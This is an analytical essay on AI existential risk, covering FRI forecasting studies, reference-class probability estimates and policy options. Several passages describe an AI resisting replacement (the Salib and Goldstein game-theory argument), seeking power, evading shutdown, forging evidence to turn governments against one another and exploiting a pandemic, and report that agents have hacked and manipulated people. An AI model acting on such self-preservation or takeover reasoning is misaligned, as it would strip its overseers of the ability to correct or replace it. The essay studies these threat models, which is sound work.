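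Anthropic said in September that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research work but was not fully autonomous on any part the company measured. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure needs an outside check. OpenAI likewise said people still set its research priorities.

Epoch ran a similar test on its own work, giving six models 11 tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judging the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models met 65% of the requirements on average. A report that meets two-thirds of the requirements may still be useless, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, answered "not yet" to the question of whether AI could automate Epoch. The test covers only one small organisation and work done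 at a computer, so it gives no evidence about whether machines could run a power station or a chip factory.

AI developers also depend on their AI systems. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These choices were hypothetical, but a company that values agents this highly would give up a lot by switching them off after an incident.

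### Slow adoption in the wider economy

Outside the AI companies, adoption looks more like that of earlier inventions. In US Census Bureau surveys, the share of firms using AI rose only from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026, although AI models improved a great deal in that time. The surveys don't measure how much work AI does, because they count a firm that uses AI occasionally the same as one that has reorganised around it. Use by individuals may be growing faster, since Stewart reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled.

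More activity doesn't necessarily mean more output. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found in 2026 that AI had raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads had not risen to match. Programmers still had to test the code and decide what was worth releasing. Factories were similarly slow to gain from electric power. Releases are an imperfect measure, though, because a company can improve a product it already sells or write software for its own use.

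AI companies are adopting their own systems much faster than most firms are adopting AI. OpenAI (2026) reported that its median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using over $600 worth of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 worth by October. AI companies are among the users that the AI Futures Project expected to matter most. The Census figures are good evidence that most firms have time to adapt to the AI they have now, but much weaker evidence about how soon AI companies will build something that the rest of society can't adapt to in time.

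## What forecasters and experts believe

In April 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would destroy humanity, and they debated the question for two months. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the 11 sceptics ended with a median forecast of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100. The median among the 11 "concerned" participants was 20%. Both groups had the same evidence about AI, so the study offers a rare chance to see whether such a gap comes from comparing AI to different things.

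### From a tournament to a long argument

FRI had found a similar gap in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records on questions about world events) estimated the chances of disasters and tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe, which the tournament defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Neither group changed the other's views much. Critics suspected that the superforecasters had never heard the case for worrying about AI from anyone who could argue it well.

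FRI designed the 2023 study partly to test that suspicion. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, whom FRI expected to give forecasts above 10%. FRI found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

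The sceptics read essays that made the case for concern. Everyone debated on a private forum and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other group, where they had to summarise each other's views. Sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and concerned participants spent a median of 31.

The forecasts cover only existential catastrophe, which the study defined as human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. A future in which billions of people lived under AI control would not count. One concerned participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over without killing everyone, though they had not become more confident that people would stay in control.

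### How little the forecasts moved

The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they were reacting to the news. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously than these participants had expected. Not counting one sceptic who corrected a typing error, five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

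In a survey at the end, each group could list the other's main arguments in much the same terms the other group used, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why so little changed. The medians also hide variation within each group. By the end, the most worried sceptic put the risk at 2%, and the least worried concerned participant put it at 2.4%.

Readers disagreed about what this showed when the Forecasting Research Institute posted a summary online. One argued that a long argument that fails to persuade clever people with good forecasting records is probably not good enough. The reader added that the superforecasters had little to lose by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%, whereas people who work on AI safety would like to think their work is vital. The point about motives is fair, but the superforecasters earned their records on questions that are typically resolved within two years. Rosenberg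 and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technology well over many decades.

### What would change their minds

The participants and FRI came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", questions about the near future whose answers might change someone's forecast for 2100. FRI collected forecasts on the most promising ones. The question that most reduced the disagreement between the groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 25%.

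Even this question would do little to close the gap. Take a sceptic whom the study calls Blake, at 0.2%, and a concerned participant called Yael, at 22.9%. If the answer turned out to be yes, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, so they would be about 30 percentage points apart. If it was no, Yael would drop to 19.4% and they would be about 19 points apart. The study combined their views into a 22% chance of a yes, which gives:

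*expected gap = 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 percentage points*

The two sides started 22.7 points apart. Learning whether the dangerous abilities appear would narrow that gap by about one point, or roughly 5%, mostly because the concerned participant would be less worried if the abilities did not appear.

For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. If at least three of five named AI alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate to 6%, while the median sceptic would keep theirs the same. The two groups therefore disagreed about whose judgement counts as evidence, as well as about AI.

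### The disagreement behind the gap

Both groups thought very capable AI was likely by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would by then outperform people at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Many sceptics thought the remaining tasks would matter a great deal and that robots would take much longer. They also expected society to respond to danger, and thought killing every human would be hard even for an advanced AI.

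A survey that one participant suggested shows where the groups were furthest apart. It asked about a range of outcomes by 2100:

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| People deliberately use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI deliberately causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect | 3% | 0.01% |
| AI, or people using it, cause the population to fall by more than half, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
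| Life becomes very bad for most people, mainly because of how others use AI | 2% | 4% |
| Life becomes very bad for most people, mainly because of AI itself | 1% | 2.5% |
| Powerful AI exists but is not widely used | 4% | 20.4% |

The concerned group's median forecast for extinction through human misuse of AI was about 18 times the sceptics'. Its median for extinction that AI brings about deliberately was about 800 times theirs, by the study's unrounded figures. The difficulty of killing everyone should lower both forecasts, so it can't explain why the second gap is so much wider. The most likely explanation is that the sceptics doubted AI would pursue such a goal by itself. Pursuing its own goals is the feature that most separates a new species from a new technology, and the groups disagreed about it far more than about the danger of AI as a weapon.

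The groups also disagreed about how fast the economy would grow. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. No sceptic's forecast was as high as the lowest in the concerned group. Ten participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, and four saw no effect. One of the eight pointed out that the question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so growth that fast would mean people had learned to control very powerful systems.

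### Whether participants reasoned from inventions or from species

According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the concerned group started from the idea that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents, while the sceptics started from the idea that the world usually changes slowly. The record of inventions is part of the evidence for the sceptics' idea, which is broader than the new-technology view.

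The participants' own comments fit this description only in part. Some sceptics did reason from inventions, expecting AI to remain a tool with effects like those of the internet. They recalled how slowly people give up old technology and how wrong the fears about the Y2K computer bug had proved. One concerned participant likened the power a highly capable AI would have over the planet to the power humans have over it relative to other mammals.

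But sceptics also compared AI to a new species. Blake asked who would bother to hunt down every cockroach. That is a reasonable objection to the claim that AI would exterminate people on purpose, but cockroaches do well in human cities, and animals that needed land people wanted have often done badly. Another sceptic raised their forecast from 0.4% to 1.1%, partly because of the period in which AI would be gaining control without yet being clearly superior. They compared this period to the "Thucydides Trap", the idea from international relations that a rising power and an established one tend to end up at war.

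Some of the concerned participants thought no reference class was much use for AI and argued from how the technology works, so the group's high forecasts didn't depend only on comparisons with Neanderthals or mammoths.

One concerned participant lowered their forecast from 22.9% to 17.5% because they found the record of *Homo sapiens* driving other human species extinct less bleak than they had thought. They kept most of their original estimate, so they must have had other reasons for it.

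The journalist Dylan Matthews drew the contrast more sharply in Vox's *Why can’t anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024). In his reading, the pessimists see superhuman AI as something like the arrival of a superhuman alien species, which leaves the optimists to show why it wouldn't end in disaster. The alien comparison is his own illustration, as is his claim that *Homo sapiens* killed off *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals, which goes well beyond the evidence. He described the optimists as expecting human-level AI to take longer and to need better robots, not as reasoning from past inventions.

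### The next thousand years

The groups' forecasts were much closer when FRI asked about a longer period and a wider set of harms. These included extinction, a fall of more than half in the population, and a drop in the median country's average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10 (it was about 5.7 in 2020–22). The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one of these within a thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%.

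They expected the harm at different times. For the period before 2100, the concerned median was 35% and the sceptics' was 7.6%. For 2100 to 2200 the figures were 3% and 12%, and for the following eight centuries 1% and 20%. (The sceptics' three figures add up to more than 30% because medians of separate answers needn't add up.)

The two groups may also have had different harms in mind. In their forecasts for 2100, most of the concerned group's risk came from extinction, while nearly all of the sceptics' came from misery or mass death that left survivors. FRI didn't ask for the same breakdown over a thousand years, so the agreement on 30–40% may not extend to extinction.

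Participants also estimated when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never", but most gave a date. Most sceptics therefore accepted that AI would probably reach the position the second-species argument describes, though they thought it would take centuries. Some participants did not regard this as a bad outcome.

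### What has happened since 2023

All these forecasts predate the incidents of 2026, but one of the study's questions described similar events. It asked whether, by 2030, an AI system that had cost at least $10 million would seek power, for example by hacking or by manipulating people, and its developer would then try to disable or destroy it. The median sceptic gave this a 5% chance and the median concerned participant 30%. AI agents have since both hacked and manipulated people, and OpenAI has paused access to a model that misbehaved. The judges would have to decide whether a pause counts as disabling a system. Sceptics said that real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory, but even if the judges decided that it did count, the median sceptic's forecast of the risk from advanced AI would rise only to 0.2%, going by the answers given in 2023.

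The earlier tournament's forecasts underestimated AI progress. The median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. According to FRI's scoring of the tournament that year, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across all settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people with better short-term records were not noticeably more or less worried about extinction.

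These results weaken the sceptics' assumption of slow change, but only for AI's abilities. They don't show whether society will change as quickly or what goals AI systems will have.

### Large surveys and small panels

A larger survey, by AI Impacts, did not choose participants for their opinions. It polled AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round had 2,778 participants, about 15% of those invited. Their median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The survey asked other participants about the same outcome resulting specifically from a failure to control AI, and their median was 10%. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so either the wording affected the answers or the two groups happened to differ. Researchers who build AI also have no proven skill at predicting its effects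 on society.

FRI chose its 22 participants because they held opposing views, so its study doesn't show how common either view is. This selection also makes it hard to tell whether the comparisons participants used influenced their forecasts. The concerned participants came largely from a community where the second-species argument is familiar, so they might have used it even if they had reached their forecasts another way. FRI also didn't count how many participants relied on each comparison or ask anyone to make a separate forecast from each one.

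A study could test this by randomly assigning people to read about the history of either inventions or species extinctions before making their forecasts. The difference between the two groups' forecasts would show how much the comparison affects people's estimates, but even a large difference would not show which comparison is right.

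## Probability estimates from each comparison

In 2023, Freitas-Groff tried to calculate from the historical record how likely AI is to cause human extinction if it resembles past inventions, and how likely if it resembles past species. He entered the essay in a contest for work that might change Open Philanthropy's views on AI. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reports that the essay won one of two second prizes among 135 entries, and that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays.

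Freitas-Groff calls his work "a rough, non-academic exercise", and some of its figures are inconsistent. For example, his main estimate for species is 6.69% in the summary and 8.24% in the section that derives it. Steinhardt's forecast in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* is about the death of a tenth of humanity, so it can't be used to check the extinction figures below.

### The fifty-year figures

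All the estimates assume that superhuman AI arrives and cover the fifty years after that. Someone who doubts it will arrive would have to multiply them by the chance that it does. For each class, Freitas-Groff averaged several estimates, giving more weight to those he found more plausible. "Resources" means the share AI would control of the resources people could otherwise use.

| Reference class | Human extinction | Resources taken over |
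|---|---|---|
| More capable species | 6.69% | 5.99% |
| Past inventions | 3.94% | 13.67% (the chance that an invention transforms the world, not a share) |
| Defective products | 2.29% | No estimate |
| AI systems up to 2023 | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and engineered diseases | 0.0054% | No estimate |
| Governments and companies | No estimate | 20% |

The extinction estimate based on species is less than twice the estimate based on inventions, but the estimate based on inventions is about 700 times the one based on known extinction threats. Someone who sees AI as a new technology could reasonably use either inventions or known threats, since the known threats include nuclear war and synthetic biology. In this exercise, the choice between inventions and species matters much less than how the forecaster treats dangers that have never killed everyone.

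Freitas-Groff found defective products and existing AI systems the least informative reference classes for estimating extinction risk. Manufacturers recalled 58.5% of car models within fifty years of production, but he put the chance that a defective component kills its owner at about three in a billion. A forecaster can get almost any number from this class by changing what counts as a defect. For AI, he had few fatal incidents, and none of the curves he fitted to the deaths passed a statistical test.

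### Which newcomers belong in the class

The species figure started from 17 estimates. Four describe the effects of humans: the loss of 50% of large-animal species, 67% of large-animal genera and 34% of large and medium-sized mammals, and a projected loss of 16% of all mammal species within a century. Their average is about 42%. Ten more come from dividing those four figures by counts of apes or primates. The last three concern invasive mammals, mostly their effect on island birds, and all are below 1%.

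Freitas-Groff divided the human figures because other intelligent animals have, to his knowledge, caused no extinctions. There are eight living species of great ape, including humans. If the arrival of humans cost 50% of large-animal species and the arrival of the other seven apes cost none, the average is 6.25%. He made the same calculation for primates and for genera:

| Newcomers in the class | Large-animal species lost | Large-animal genera lost |
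|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | 50% | 67% |
| The average great ape | 6.25% (8 species) | 16.8% (4 genera) |
| The average primate | 0.11% (450 species) | 0.93% (72 genera) |

The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study had median forecasts of 0.12% and 20%, both within the range from 0.11% to 67%. People could accept every fact about the extinctions and still disagree as much as the two groups did.

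The best argument for dividing is that it corrects for hindsight. People think of humans as the typical intelligent newcomer because humans did so much damage. A forecaster who knew only that a clever new ape had evolved would have had little reason to expect mass extinctions, since the other apes caused none.

But it is odd for an estimate of the risk from AI to depend on the number of great ape species. In 2017 biologists recognised a third species of orangutan, which raised that number from seven to eight. By this method, the change lowered the estimate from 7.1% to 6.25%, although it had nothing to do with AI. Counting genera instead of species raises the average great ape's figure from 6.25% to 16.8%, although the extinctions are the same.

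The division makes more sense as a statement of doubt. Multiplying 50% by one-eighth assumes a one-in-eight chance that AI would affect people as humans affected large animals, and no chance of extinction otherwise. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely would get 25%. Counting apes can't determine the right fraction, which depends on whether AI has the features that made humans so destructive, such as the ability to build up knowledge and to live on many different resources.

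Freitas-Groff similarly concedes that the human case may be exceptional, which favours a lower figure. But he adds that humans are probably also the most intelligent species, and that if intelligence is what made their case exceptional, a superintelligent AI could be more dangerous to people than people have been to other animals.

### From a share of species to the chance for one

Even the undivided 50% is the chance of extinction only for a species chosen at random by someone who knows nothing else about it. A newcomer might reach a region with 100 large species, half of which breed slowly, and wipe out 45 of the slow breeders and five of the others. The region would lose 50% of its species, but the chance of extinction would be 90% for a slow breeder and 10% for any other species.

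Humans breed slowly, like many of the animals that disappeared, but they are unusually intelligent, and there are billions of them, spread across every inhabited continent. Steinhardt cites Dembitzer and colleagues (2022), who claim that more intelligent mammals were less likely to die out in these extinctions. If that is right, the average loss overstates the danger to an intelligent incumbent. But this advantage might disappear when the newcomer is more intelligent than the incumbent.

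The large number of extinct species also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Mammoths, ground sloths and giant kangaroos all encountered humans, so their extinctions provide many observations of how other species fared against us, but only one of what happens when a species far more intelligent than all the others appears.

The losses were spread over about 36,000 years. At a constant rate, losing half of all species in that time means losing only about 0.1% in fifty years. A forecaster who applies the full 50% to the first fifty years of superhuman AI therefore has to assume that AI would act about 720 times as fast as humans did.

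Freitas-Groff combined two assumptions about speed. Under the first, AI changes the world no faster than a biological species does, so he set the human-based extinction rates to zero for the first fifty years. Under the second, he measured time by the amount of computing. Using Cotra's estimates, he reasoned that within fifty years AI would perform as many computations as humanity did before the animals died out, so he applied the full extinction rates. Combining the two assumptions lowers the species mean from 8.91% over AI's entire lifetime to 6.69% over fifty years.

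Computing is a doubtful measure of time here, because some delays don't get shorter when an AI thinks faster. The second assumption is therefore a better fit for an AI that mainly needs to work out a plan than for one that needs to build an industry.

### When nothing has happened yet

No invention has caused human extinction, so the observed base rate is zero. That doesn't show that the next invention can't cause it, just as nine trips without an accident don't show that driving is perfectly safe. Freitas-Groff therefore started with a prior, which is a belief about the unknown rate before looking at any cases, and then used the cases to update it.

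His prior was a Beta distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about a rate. It has two parameters, and its mean is the first divided by their sum. He set both to 0.5, so the starting estimate was 50%. The update adds the number of extinctions to the first parameter and the number of harmless inventions to the second. After n inventions and no extinctions, the parameters are 0.5 and n + 0.5, which gives:

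*estimated chance of extinction from the next invention = 0.5 / (n + 1)*

The estimate depends on how many past inventions seemed threatening enough to count, and Freitas-Groff counted them in three ways. His results imply a first count of nine distinct categories of threatening invention, which gives 5.0%, and a second of 81 individual inventions, which gives 0.61%. For the third, he used the share of today's emerging technologies that people plausibly regard as extinction risks to estimate how many past inventions would have seemed equally threatening. That count was about 6.9, which gives 6.33%. The mean of 3.94% is close to the simple average of the three.

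Strangely, this method lowers the estimated risk from AI for each additional category of invention that people once feared, whether or not those inventions resembled AI. If a historian found ten more categories that once seemed able to end humanity, the estimate from categories would fall from 5.0% to 2.5%.

The prior affects the estimate even more than the count does. With no extinctions, the estimate is the prior's first parameter divided by the sum of both parameters and n, so a first parameter close to zero makes the estimate close to zero. The table compares the prior that Freitas-Groff used with two others.

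| Parameters of the prior | Estimate before any cases | After 9 harmless categories | After 81 harmless inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 9.1% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% | 5.0% | 0.61% |
| 0.01 and 0.99 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.012% |

All three rows use the same history, in which inventions caused no extinctions. That record lowers every estimate, but it doesn't determine which row a forecaster should start from. Few people would have given an early steam engine a 50% chance of ending humanity. Freitas-Groff suggests treating his result as an upper bound because it ignores everything else people know, including how long humans have survived. The 3.94% is therefore not a measured rate of disaster among inventions.

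He also calculated how dangerous inventions could be without making the absence of extinction very surprising. If each of nine categories had a 40% chance of causing extinction, there would still be a 1% chance that none of them did. For 81 inventions, a 5.5% risk from each would give the same 1% chance. A clean record over so few cases therefore rules out only very high risks.

The clean record is even weaker evidence than this because nobody would be alive to count an invention that had caused extinction, so anyone counting such inventions is certain to find none. Near misses and smaller disasters don't have this problem, since people survive to record them, but they show only how often inventions cause serious harm, not how often that harm leads to extinction.

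### Threats with a physical estimate

None of the known threats has caused human extinction, but scientists can estimate the risk from each by studying how it could kill people. Freitas-Groff collected estimates for asteroids, exploding stars, pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers. His sources imply a chance over fifty years of about 0.0025% for nuclear war and 0.005% for synthetic biology. The highest figure, 0.056% for bioterrorism, comes from extending the pattern of past attacks to one that kills eight billion people, far beyond any attack on record. Some of the figures cover permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction.

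The mean of 0.0054% is close to an estimate from fossils. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* gives an average of about one extinction per species per million years, or 0.005% in fifty years. The agreement is partly a coincidence, since most of the fossil extinctions had nothing to do with weapons or laboratories. Still, it shows that 0.0054% is roughly the risk an ordinary species faces in a typical fifty-year period. The dispute about AI is over whether its arrival would be a typical event.

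Freitas-Groff expects this class to give too low a figure for AI, because an AI with a goal might look for the survivors of a disaster that killed most people, and an asteroid would not. He also allows that the figure could be too high, because scientists have established how asteroids and pandemics kill, while the case that AI is dangerous still rests largely on argument. His first point applies only if AI has goals of its own, so the class matches AI as a tool much better than AI as a rival.

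### Why the estimates for resources are higher

Freitas-Groff was surprised that AI seemed much more likely to take over resources than to cause extinction. His overall averages were about 16–26% for the share of resources AI would take over and 0.03–4% for the chance of extinction. The gap comes from the non-species classes, which need closer inspection. In the species class, the share of resources is slightly lower than the chance of extinction.

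Governments and companies receive a high probability because they control so many resources. The US central government spends 33% of GDP, and companies hold more than half of the world's assets by one estimate. But people run these organisations and own the companies, often for their own benefit. If AI controlled a fifth of the economy the way a pension fund controls shares, its customers might be richer and still in charge. Freitas-Groff notes that takeover, as he defines it, could even increase what humanity can achieve.

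The 30.5% estimate for existing AI systems comes from extending forecasts of automation, so it measures how much work machines might do rather than who would decide what they do. It is also miscalculated, because it is an average but is lower than all the estimates behind it, which range from 34.3% to 69.3%.

For species, the result depends on which resource one chooses. Humans use about half of the world's land, but humans and their livestock make up only 0.016% of all living matter, and Freitas-Groff averaged both figures with several others. Neither figure measures loss of control well. A government can decide what happens to a forest that nobody farms, so the animals there have lost control of their future even though people don't use the land.

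These figures can't be averaged, because the one for inventions is the chance of an event and the others are shares. AI's expected share of control is 10% if it has a 10% chance of controlling everything and otherwise controls nothing, and it is also 10% if AI is certain to control a tenth of everything. People would need to prepare very differently for those two futures.

### Two kinds of average

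Combining the extinction estimates requires a choice of average. The arithmetic mean adds the estimates and divides by their number, while the geometric mean multiplies n estimates and takes the nth root. If one reference class gives 10% and another gives 0.001%, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean is 0.1%. The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the high estimate, whereas the geometric mean is 100 times lower than the high estimate and 100 times higher than the low one.

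Freitas-Groff reports both means, but he applies the geometric mean to odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). This makes little difference when chances are small. His estimate of the chance of extinction within fifty years, across all classes, is 3.75% by the arithmetic mean and 0.032% by the geometric mean, so the choice of mean changes the estimate more than a hundredfold. For species, the two means are 6.69% and 0.52%.

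The geometric mean is useful when several forecasters estimate the same quantity and some of them are wrong by a large factor. But it is very sensitive to extremely small numbers. For example, the known threats include a collapse of the vacuum of space, which has a yearly chance of at most 1 in 10⁶⁶⁰. If that estimate counted equally with the 15 other yearly estimates for individual threats, the geometric mean would fall below 1 in 10⁴⁰, even though the risk from asteroids and pandemics had not changed. A single zero would make the mean zero, which is why Freitas-Groff replaced zeros with the next-lowest estimate.

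The arithmetic mean is the right choice when the classes stand for different ways the world might be. Suppose there is an even chance that AI will behave like a new species or like one of the known threats, and that each class gives the correct risk in its own case. The overall risk is then half of one figure plus half of the other:

*overall risk = w × risk if AI is like a new species + (1 − w) × risk if it isn't*

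Here w is the chance that the species comparison is the right one. If w is one half, combining the species comparison with inventions gives 5.3%, and combining it with known threats gives 3.3%. The table shows the results for other values of w. Its last column uses the undivided 50% for humans instead of the species mean of 6.69%.

| Weight on species (w) | Species mean with inventions | Species mean with known threats | Humans alone with known threats |
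|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.9% | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| 10% | 4.2% | 0.67% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 3.3% | 25% |
| 90% | 6.4% | 6.0% | 45% |

If the inventions figure is right, even someone certain of the new-technology view should put the risk at 3.9%. But most of that figure comes from a prior that few people would accept for other inventions. If the known threats are a better guide to the risk from AI as an ordinary technology, nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that AI isn't one. A forecaster who is 90% sure of the new-technology view should then still put the risk at 0.67% or 5%, depending on whether the other apes belong in the species class.

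### Adjusting the starting point

Freitas-Groff suggests using odds to adjust his figures for other evidence. A forecaster estimates how many times more likely the evidence would be if AI were going to cause extinction than if it weren't, then multiplies the odds of extinction by that number. Multiplying the odds by three raises a starting estimate of 5.3% to about 14%, but raises one of 0.0054% to only 0.016%. Raising the lower estimate to 5% would require multiplying the odds by about a thousand, so two people who start from these different estimates can agree about every test of AI and still disagree widely about the risk.

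Evidence can also change the weights on the classes. This kind of evidence is easier to judge because it concerns what AI is like now. Suppose a forecaster gives the species comparison a weight of 10%. Researchers then find that AI systems keep goals of their own from one task to the next, which the forecaster considers nine times as likely if AI is like a new species as if it isn't. The odds rise from 1:9 to 9:9, so the weight becomes 50%. The forecast rises from 0.67% to 3.3% if the remaining weight is on the known threats, but only from 4.2% to 5.3% if it is on the inventions estimate.

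## What each comparison implies for policy and for other catastrophic risks

The forecasts so far concern harm that AI itself might cause, but AI would also change the chance of disasters that people can cause without it. The two views lead to different ways of estimating that change. An engineered pandemic is a useful example because AI could help both the attackers and the people trying to stop them.

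### An engineered pandemic

If AI is a technology, its effect depends on who uses it and how soon. Suppose that one group a year seriously tries to start a pandemic, that 1% of attempts produce a dangerous pathogen, and that half of those pathogens spread before anyone can contain them. The yearly risk is 0.5%. Then suppose that AI triples the attackers' success rate to 3%, while faster detection and better vaccines halve the chance that a pathogen spreads. The risk rises to 0.75%. If companies that sell synthetic DNA also got better at spotting dangerous orders, bringing the attackers' success rate back to 1%, the risk would fall to 0.25%. The numbers are invented, but they show that the same technology could raise or lower the risk.

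Kapoor and Narayanan would concentrate on the steps an attacker must take after getting information. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they point out that an attacker also needs materials, special equipment and practical skill. They recommend screening orders for synthetic biology, tracking dangerous materials, and having trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI to find gaps in the defences. These measures would help even against an attacker who never used AI. In an earlier essay, they wrote that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about bioweapons is already online. That understates the difference, since an AI might be able to work out why an amateur's experiment failed, which a web page can't do.

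They expect slow adoption to protect workers, but it gives no protection here. They accept that an attacker can use a new model without waiting for an organisation to adopt it, whereas hospitals and vaccine makers do have to wait. In the example, the risk would be 1.5% while attackers had AI and defenders did not. Giving defenders early access helps most when they can act quickly. A programmer may fix a software flaw in days, but the first COVID-19 vaccines were authorised about eleven months after the virus's genome was published.

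If AI is a new actor, its own aims matter too. It can't catch a human disease, but as long as it needs people to run power stations, a pandemic endangers it too, so it has a reason to reduce the risk. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, imagine an AI that gives people a vaccine formula if they maintain its servers in return. An AI that no longer needed people might start a pandemic itself, and Salib and Goldstein list bioterrorism among the means it could use. If governments in an emergency gave it control of laboratories and supplies, it might also exploit a pandemic it had not caused, as Cortés exploited smallpox.

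The two views therefore differ on how much of the defences AI should run. Using AI to screen DNA orders makes sense if AI is a tool. If AI has its own aims, people also need a check that doesn't depend on it, because it could otherwise approve its own order.

### Nuclear war

Wider access to AI would probably create few new nuclear powers, because the materials for a bomb are very hard to obtain. The larger effect would be on the nine countries that already have nuclear weapons. AI might help them recognise a false alarm or verify a treaty. It might also leave leaders less time to decide, or make one country fear that another could find and destroy its submarines. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their argument, so their case for wide access doesn't cover these dangers.

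An AI with lasting goals would have a stronger reason to prevent a nuclear war than a pandemic, because bombs would destroy the power stations and chip factories it needed. But it might exploit the fear of war, for example by forging evidence of an attack to turn governments against one another. Even if AI had no goals, a government might attack a rival that seemed close to building an unbeatable AI.

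### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience as a general policy, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). They think these limits would become more intrusive as training gets cheaper. They also think the limits would concentrate power in a few companies, give only those companies' researchers the deep access that safety research needs, and leave everyone exposed to the same faults, as when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

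*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* also argues on moral grounds that a government should not restrict freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The later essay gives encryption software as a historical warning. The US government once restricted its export and investigated a programmer for releasing some. The government later lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. This is a good precedent if AI is a tool, but a weaker one if AI could act against the people who release it, which encryption software could never have done.

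Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some of their own proposals could backfire. Open models and competing regulators would help if AI is a normal technology, but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously for now and being ready to change course. Changing course on open models would be difficult because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, just as an established invasive species is much harder to remove than to keep out.

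People who expect a new species more often want to delay it or not build it at all, because humans have the most control before it arrives. But the comparison people choose doesn't fully determine the policy they support. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis but still suggests that their policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that if AI is so unusual, the West can't risk slowing its defences while its adversaries improve their weapons.

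### Agreements and rights for AI

The colonial record suggests two other responses. One is for humans to unite, because Cortés won by joining a conflict between local states. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that uniting against a superintelligence would require central control over AI, which is what they most want to avoid. The other response is to make agreements that remain enforceable. The Spaniards broke treaties with their allies once they could do so without serious loss, so a treaty with a newcomer is safe only while the newcomer would lose something by breaking it.

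Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose to create such a deterrent by giving AI legal rights. They argue that present law puts people and AI in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would rather replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI has a reason to resist, because it can't achieve its goals once it is replaced. The table shows this with invented payoffs, listing the people's first and the AI's second.

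| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **People attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI keeps the peace, people get a payoff of 5 by attacking and 3 by keeping the peace. If the AI attacks, they get 1 by attacking and 0 by keeping the peace. The AI faces the same payoffs, so both sides attack and each gets 1.

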